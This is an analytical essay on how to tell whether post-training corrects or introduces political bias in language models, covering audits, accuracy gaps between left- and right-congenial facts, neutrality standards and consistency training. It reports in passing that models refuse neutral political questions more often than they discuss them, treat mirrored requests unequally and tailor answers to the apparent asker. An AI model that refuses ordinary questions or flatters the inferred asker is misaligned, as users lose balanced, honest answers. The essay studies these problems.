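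The 30-word limit can't fully explain why OpenAI's model usually left out the right-leaning argument, because Gemini fitted both sides into the same space. The critic's own results also show some lean in longer answers. When questions on which one party's voters overwhelmingly reject the position coded as theirs were excluded, only 16% of GPT-5.5's answers were left-only, but 73% showed at least a slight preference for the left. Language models scored the answers, so the 73% figure depends on what they counted as a slight preference.

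Some of the questions were also a poor measure of partisanship. One was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories for resources. Schaul classed arguments for conquest as right-leaning, though many conservatives would reject them. Opposing conquest therefore raises a model's left-leaning total, even if the model doesn't favour Democrats.

The audit is therefore good evidence of which arguments a model puts first under tight constraints, but a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT users get one-sided answers. It is compatible with Claude's score of about 95% on Anthropic's test, which measures whether Claude helps people on both sides equally well. Schaul tested what it argues when the user hasn't taken a side.

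### Unintended effects and unannounced changes

A model trained to follow a published rule may not always follow it. OpenAI lists several reasons why its released models don't fully follow the Model Spec. Training may lag behind a new version of the document, can't cover every situation, and can "inadvertently teach" behaviour that the Spec forbids. A model may also give the right replies in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere.

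A rule about political balance can easily go wrong in this last way. Suppose training rewards a model for presenting two sides on abortion, gun control and taxes. The model could learn to present both sides when reasonable people disagree about values, or whenever a question sounds political. Both habits would earn the same reward in training, but if a user asked whether vaccines cause autism, the second would lead the model to give a false claim the same weight as the evidence. Gemini's answer on conquest may be an example, since no other model in the Post's audit offered an argument in favour.

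Training a model to avoid opinions can also teach it to avoid the subject. In the neutral WildChat examples that Bhatia and colleagues inspected, refusals outnumbered balanced discussions. OpenAI's test discourages this by counting unjustified refusals as bias.

As an example, the executive order describes an image-generation model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers because its developer had put diversity ahead of accuracy. Google's Gemini produced images of this kind in early 2024. Google explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong, so the historical errors were an unintended effect of a deliberate policy.

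OpenAI argues that publishing how a model should behave helps people tell whether a behaviour "is a bug or a feature". Outsiders can judge this only if the published rules cover the behaviour. For example, if ChatGPT endorses single-payer healthcare in answer to a neutral question, that is a bug by the standard of OpenAI's Model Spec, whatever caused it.

They also can't conclude that an unannounced shift was an accident. OpenAI states that the Model Spec isn't a complete account of its training or of every internal policy distinction. Developers make many political choices that outsiders rarely see, such as instructions to raters, filters on training data and the selection of a teacher model. The public knows about the filter that removed "Chinese political values" from Olmo 3's training examples only because the Allen Institute documents its data so thoroughly. Another company could apply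 a similar filter, or the opposite one, without telling anyone.

In many of these cases, a company's rater instructions, data filters and scores for intermediate models would show whether it had sought a change, noticed it or missed it. Vought's guidance lets federal agencies request some of this information, including details of changes made to satisfy foreign governments, but it doesn't require anyone to publish it.

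## Telling a corrected distortion from an introduced one

A company's records might show that it meant to change a model's political answers, but neither they nor a comparison with the base model can show whether the change was an improvement. Suppose post-training makes a model say more often that human activity has caused most recent global warming, and also that governments should abolish the death penalty. On a questionnaire, both changes move the model to the left. The answer on warming is now closer to the evidence, so post-training has corrected an error. Evidence alone can't settle whether governments should abolish the death penalty, so whether that change is a distortion depends on a separate standard for how a model should treat moral disagreements.

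Using the base model as the standard would mean treating its pretraining text as neutral, even though that text contains myths and more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones. Aldahoul and colleagues object more broadly to the term "political bias". In statistics, bias is a difference from the true value, but in politics it usually means a departure from neutrality, which has no agreed definition. They therefore report which voters or legislators a model resembles. This is more precise, but calling a resemblance to strong Democrats a fault still requires deciding whom the model should resemble.

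Some changes need no political standard. Post-training that makes a calibrated model overconfident has introduced an error, whatever the subject.

### Settled facts

The standard for settled facts is the truth, but overall accuracy isn't enough, because a model's errors can favour one side. Researchers can check for this by sorting questions by which side would welcome the true answer. In the United States, the left tends to welcome the fact that humans are warming the climate, while the right tends to welcome the fact that nuclear power causes far fewer deaths per unit of electricity than coal.

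Imagine a test of 100 factual questions, each with two possible answers, one congenial to the left and one to the right. Let N_L and N_R be the numbers of questions whose true answer is congenial to the left and to the right, and a_L and a_R the model's accuracy on each group. The number of left-congenial answers is then

N_L × a_L + N_R × (1 − a_R),

because a wrong answer to a question in the right-congenial group is congenial to the left.

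| Model | True answers congenial to left / right | Accuracy on each group | Overall accuracy | Left-congenial answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50 / 50 | 60% / 60% | 60% | 50 |
| After even training | 50 / 50 | 85% / 85% | 85% | 50 |
| After uneven training | 50 / 50 | 90% / 60% | 75% | 65 |
| Base, other questions | 70 / 30 | 60% / 60% | 60% | 54 |
| After training, other questions | 70 / 30 | 90% / 90% | 90% | 66 |

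Raising accuracy from 60% to 85% on both groups is a correction. Uneven training also raises overall accuracy, to 75%, by removing three quarters of the errors that favoured the right and none of those that favoured the left. It adds no errors, but 20 of the remaining 25 favour the left, compared with 20 of 40 before. A developer who reported only the improvement in accuracy, or a critic who reported only the distortion in lean, would give an incomplete account of the result.

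With the other set of questions, left-congenial answers rise from 54 to 66 without any favouritism, since the model is equally accurate on both groups of questions before post-training and again after it. A perfect model would give 70. Raw error counts are misleading here. At 60% accuracy, 28 errors favour the right and 12 favour the left because more of the true answers are congenial to the left. Researchers therefore need to compare the error rates of the two groups.

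A correction can also move a model to the right. On the evenly split test, a base model might score 90% on questions whose correct answer is left-congenial and 60% on those whose correct answer is right-congenial. If its post-trained version scored 85% on both groups, left-congenial answers would fall from 65 to 50 out of 100.

With only 50 questions in each group and 60% accuracy, the gap between the groups has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so a 10-point gap could easily be chance. Detecting a gap that size reliably would take several hundred questions per group.

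### Unequal accuracy in economics

In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) started with 10,490 findings from leading economics and finance journals, each about the effect of one thing on another, such as a minimum wage on hiring. Four language models, which weren't given the published results, classified the effect that a supporter of government intervention and a supporter of free markets would each expect. The two expectations differed for 1,056 findings, and for 878 of these the published result matched one of them. Two economics professors reviewed a sample of 126 classifications, and each accepted more than 93%.

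Twenty models then predicted the results. On average, they were right 70.3% of the time when the result matched the interventionist expectation and 59.8% when it matched the market one. Seventeen models did better on interventionist results, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 did slightly better on market results. The average gap was 20.2 points for healthcare and 1.0 for trade. When Lee and colleagues matched the two groups of findings by subject and estimated difficulty, an average gap of 9.5 points remained.

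Lee and colleagues interpret the gap as ideological distortion, but sensible guessing could produce one of the same size. Of the 878 results, 57.7% matched the interventionist expectation. Suppose a model can reliably answer 30% of the questions and guesses the rest in that same proportion. Its accuracy on interventionist results would be

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.577 ≈ 70.4%,

and on market results

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.423 ≈ 59.6%.

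These are almost exactly the observed averages. The models' predictions also split 59.5% to 40.5%, close to the split in the published results. Matching by difficulty wouldn't remove the effect, because a model would guess the same way on the matched questions.

This calculation is simplified, because the models could also answer that an effect was insignificant or mixed. A shared guessing habit also doesn't explain why the Claude models differed from the rest. Still, the calculation shows that unequal accuracy can come from a literature whose results mostly point one way, as well as from a political preference. Testing models on subjects where most results match the market expectation would help separate the two, because only a model that follows the literature should be more accurate on market results there. Whatever the cause, users who ask about findings that favor free markets currently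 get more wrong answers. The study compares finished models, so it doesn't show whether post-training caused the gap.

Comparing only two sides can also mislead. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) asked models questions that presupposed false claims about German parties. When a GPT model had strong, correct knowledge, it rejected the false claim in 57% of cases involving the far-right AfD and 52% of those involving the left-wing party Die Linke. If the AfD had been compared only with parties near the centre, the model would have seemed biased against the right, but much of the gap may be between parties at the extremes and the rest. However, the paper also reports that GPT rejected claims related to the AfD too readily.

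### Are true claims evenly spread between the parties?

A test in which 70 of 100 true answers favour the left isn't necessarily rigged, because a random sample of political claims needn't be balanced. Ohio State University's *Conservatives more susceptible to believing falsehoods* (2021) describes a study by Kelly Garrett and Robert Bond, who collected ten true and ten false viral political stories every two weeks in the first half of 2019. Separate raters judged whom each claim would help if it were true. They rated 65% of the true claims as helping liberals and 10% as helping conservatives. Among the false claims, they rated 46% as helping conservatives and 23% as helping liberals. A model that labelled all of these claims correctly would therefore endorse more than six that help liberals for each one that helps conservatives.

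Those figures cover what went viral in one six-month period. A Republican was president then, so accurate reports of government failings would tend to help liberals, and the split might be different under a Democrat.

Fact-checkers' own politics are another possible source of imbalance. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) uses Community Notes instead of professional fact-checkers. In this program, users of X write notes on misleading posts, and a note counts as helpful only if people who usually disagree with each other endorse it. Among English-language posts with helpful notes, 2.3 times as many came from Republicans as from Democrats. The number of posts doesn't explain this, because Democrats posted more in a random sample.

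The 2.3 ratio is roughly the product of two ratios of 1.5. Users proposed about 1.5 times as many notes on Republicans' posts as on Democrats', and other users were about 1.5 times as likely to rate the notes on Republicans' posts helpful (10.4%, compared with 6.8%). The first ratio could reflect users' politics, because they choose whose posts to check. But if they were targeting Republicans with weak complaints, one would expect other users to rate a smaller share of those notes helpful.

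Links to unreliable websites show a similar difference. According to *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites*, the share of Republican politicians' links that led to untrustworthy sites rose from 5.9% in 2016–2018 to 11.3% in 2020–2022, while the Democrats' share fell from 0.8% to 0.3%. The pattern differed in the other countries studied, so the American result may not apply elsewhere.

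The main methodological criticism is that results can depend on which claims are tested. *Truth and Bias, Left and Right* (Clemm von Hohenberg, 2023) reanalysed an earlier experiment in which Democrats were better than Republicans at telling true headlines from false ones. It drew 500 random sets of 16 headlines from the original 24, and Democrats did significantly better in only 49.2% of the sets. It also reported a new experiment with 80 news items sampled at random from Google News and three fact-checking sites. The false items were more conservative than the true ones, by about half a point on a scale from −2 to 2.

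In that experiment, liberals were better at telling true news from false, but they were also more inclined to believe news that suited their politics. Both differences tended to disappear when Clemm von Hohenberg balanced the items politically. He also warns that fact-checkers' choice of claims is hard to inspect. Greene, Pisharody and colleagues (2024) address part of this worry in *Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans*, which found that fact-checkers did not check Republican members of Congress more often than Democratic ones between 2018 and 2021. This finding doesn't show whether the verdicts were fair.

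The answers used to judge a model's accuracy can themselves be uncertain. *@Grok Is This True?* examined more than 1.6 million requests on X for fact-checks by the chatbots Grok and Perplexity. Both chatbots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often. But when both rated the same post, they agreed only 52.6% of the time, and in a sample of 100 posts, human fact-checkers agreed only 64.0% of the time. A test of settled facts should leave out claims on which competent checkers disagree.

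The American evidence makes it plausible that greater accuracy would move a model's answers on viral political claims to the left. It doesn't explain a left lean on taxes or the death penalty, because the studies count posts, links and news stories, not moral positions. The reward models trained on true and false sentences also came to favour left-leaning statements, but the cause is still unknown, so they don't settle the question.

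### Standards for value questions

Value questions have no agreed correct answers, and philosophers doubt that any answer can be neutral in every sense. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes the political philosopher John Rawls's distinction between neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect. A developer might apply the same rules to both parties and intend to help neither, yet the model could still win more votes for one of them. Rawls thought that neutrality of effect was impossible. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) agree that complete neutrality is impossible, but follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree. On that view, developers have to choose which approximation of neutrality to aim for.

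Public opinion is the easiest standard to measure, and using it makes clear what a model's lean is relative to. But a single answer can't represent a divided public. If 60% of people support a policy, a model that always supports it leaves out the views of the other 40%, while one that supports it in 60% of conversations gives different users different answers to the same question. The average can also misrepresent individual voters. Aldahoul and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 20% of voters held ideologically consistent views, and some apparent moderates may hold strong left-wing views on one issue and strong right-wing views on another. The developer of a global product would also need to choose which country's public opinion to use.

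A midpoint between the parties' positions gives neither party an advantage and is easy to explain. But it is also a political position, as Fisher and colleagues point out, and it shifts whenever a party changes its position. If one party changed its policy on trade, a model would count as biased even if its answers had stayed the same. The midpoint may also be far from what most people want, and a country with six parties has no obvious midpoint.

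A standard of equal treatment requires a model to give requests from the left and the right the same effort, tone and scrutiny. This is the most practical standard for essays and arguments because it doesn't require deciding which side is correct. But someone still has to judge which requests are equivalent, and equal treatment becomes false balance when the evidence favours one side.

A refusal avoids endorsing anyone and is easy for users to recognise, but it is unhelpful and can do harm, for example by preventing members of a minority from learning their rights. Fisher and colleagues argue that silence favours whichever side is already stronger. A model that refuses questions from only one side is biased, even though each refusal looks neutral. A model can instead reply with a related fact, but users may mistake the fact for an opinion. If a user asks how much of a budget should go to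 schools and the model replies that schools currently get 30%, the user may think the model endorses that figure.

The same change can be an improvement or a distortion, depending on the standard used to judge it. Osman and colleagues found that post-training made neutral answers more common. That is an improvement if a model should avoid taking sides, but a distortion if it should answer like voters, most of whom take sides.

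Stray (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, proposes that the best reply to a controversial question is the one that wins as much approval as possible from people on opposing sides, with similar approval from each. A reply that 70% of both groups approve of would beat one that 90% of one group and 40% of the other approve of. It would also beat a vague reply that only 30% of each group approve of. The groups don't have to be left and right, so the standard can be used in other countries.

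Stray tested approval from both sides as a standard, using politically charged questions from Reddit, with 7,434 participants and 208,152 ratings. The default replies of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama leaned liberal, but Grok's did not. The standard is flawed because both sides may like a false statement or dislike a true one.

### Training a model to treat both sides alike

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, a May 2026 study from the Center for AI Safety, tests whether models treat paired subjects equally. It uses 50 pairs, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan or gun control and Second Amendment rights. The researchers asked models to argue that each subject was good, bad, right or wrong, and worded each request five ways, making 1,000 paired requests. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to make a "blanket attack" on Islam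 and instead offered criticism of particular doctrines and movements.

Another model scored the replies on two measures. Sentiment consistency is whether the two replies in a pair use similar rhetoric and framing, and helpfulness consistency is how fully the replies do what the user asked. A model could score well on sentiment by hedging everything, or on helpfulness by writing whatever propaganda the user asked for, so the researchers trained Qwen3 14B on both measures, using GRPO and about 500 prompts for each.

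| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3 14B after consistency training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with Anthropic's neutrality prompt | 50.8% | 52.4% |

The trained Qwen beat every commercial model tested. On a separate set of paired requests published by Anthropic, its score rose from 82% to 98%. Anthropic's system prompt made Claude treat the two sides more alike but made its replies less helpful, so the average of its scores for equal treatment and helpfulness hardly changed.

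The helpfulness score is an average over all replies, so it doesn't show whether a model helps one side more than the other. A model that scored 100% on left-coded subjects and 50% on right-coded ones would get 75%, the same as a model that scored 75% on both. The trained Qwen averages 95.1%, so neither side can be below about 90%, but the scores for Claude and the original Qwen are low enough to allow a large gap between the sides.

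Equal treatment also left much of Qwen's political lean in place. The researchers asked the model to choose between US policy proposals and placed it on a scale where Joe Biden scores −9.4 and Donald Trump +9.7. Training moved Qwen from −8.1 to −5.0, still clearly on the Democratic side.

A harder problem is that the evidence for the two subjects in a pair may not be equally strong. One pair matches veganism with the carnivore diet, and one of the requests is for evidence that each is good. If the evidence for one diet is stronger, an accurate model should give unequal replies. The study's judge could in principle allow for such differences, because false balance is on its list of manipulation techniques, but the training still rewards replies midway between the study's left-wing and right-wing examples. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote those examples, and the researchers acknowledge that the examples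 may be slanted and that the subjects are mostly American.

Consistency training can reduce unequal treatment, but the study doesn't show where it came from. Alibaba had already post-trained Qwen3 14B, and the study didn't compare it with its base version.

### What users perceive as slanted

The Dartmouth and Stanford study whose questions the Washington Post reused measured slant by ordinary readers' perceptions. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the replies. On 18 of the questions, readers saw nearly all the models' replies as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats perceived one in models from seven.

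Readers saw OpenAI's models as the most slanted, with about four times as much slant as Google's. xAI's models came second, although the company promotes them as unbiased. On average, readers couldn't distinguish Google's and DeepSeek's models from neutral. When models were told to take a neutral stance, readers found their replies less slanted and higher in quality, and said they trusted them more.

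Democrats perceived the slant too, so partisan resentment can't be the whole explanation. But whether a reply seems neutral depends partly on its style. The neutral replies used more words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex", which can make a text sound fair without adding any argument from the missing side. Hall concedes that readers may see a correct answer as slanted and a neutral-sounding one as correct. He also warns that a neutral stance can reinforce the status quo.

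Readers in such a study judge each reply without seeing how the model would have treated the opposite request. Someone who reads only GPT-5.5's cautious reply about Islam can't know that the model wrote a much harsher one about Christianity. Mirrored requests reveal that difference but miss slant in answers to neutral questions, which readers can notice. The two methods therefore work better together, though neither shows whether the replies are true.

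### Questions that mix facts and values

Many political questions combine facts and values. Whether to raise the minimum wage depends partly on how it would affect pay and employment, which economists can study, and partly on how many lost jobs would be acceptable in return for higher pay, which they can't settle. Researchers can separate the factual claims in a model's reply from the value judgments and assess each by its own standard.

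Suppose a base model replies that a higher minimum wage is a bad idea because it always destroys jobs. Its post-trained version replies that supporters expect higher pay, critics expect job losses, and people disagree. The new reply treats the value question more evenly and drops a false generalisation, but it leaves out what the research has found. Where researchers disagree, the factual part of a reply should describe the range of findings and say which results are more common.

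*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* and *NewsBench*, both from October 2026, sort questions by type before judging neutrality, using standards based on norms in journalism and government. Under these standards, a model that supplies a one-sided argument when a user asks for one is neutral, and refusing is a failure. When a question contains a false premise, the model should correct it without overcorrecting. A question about what someone should do requires a balanced account of the arguments. A model may call an issue nuanced only if it is complex, which prevents it from using the word to disguise a one-sided answer. *NewsBench* also scores political lean separately from neutrality, so a left-wing essay that a user requested can lean left without being penalized.

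The split doesn't remove all disagreement, because people also argue about which questions are factual. Hall notes that things people now regard as facts may not be facts tomorrow. Researchers can at least publish their classification, so that critics can move a disputed question to the other group and see whether the result changes.

### A procedure

These methods can be combined into a test of whether post-training corrected a distortion or introduced one.

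1. Fix the standard before seeing any results. For factual questions, this means an answer key and a record of which side each true answer favours. For value questions, it means a choice such as equal treatment or closeness to a named group of voters. Otherwise it is easy to pick whichever standard makes the change look good or bad.
2. Ask mirrored questions from both sides, along with neutral ones, and vary who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, changing the apparent asker moved six models to the right eight times as much as to the left. A lean measured with only one kind of asker may therefore say little about the answers other people get.
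3. Calculate factual accuracy separately for each side, using rates and not raw counts of errors.
4. Give the same test to the base model and to the copy saved after each stage of post-training.
5. Retrain the stage where the change appears with one ingredient altered, such as the example replies, the raters or the reward model.

Suppose a model is equally accurate on left-congenial and right-congenial facts after pretraining and after supervised fine-tuning, but preference optimization opens a 30-point gap. A developer could repeat that stage with different preference pairs and change nothing else. If the gap disappears, the original pairs were responsible, but if it remains, the cause is more likely the training method or something the model had already learned. Several runs with different random seeds would show how much the gap varies by chance.
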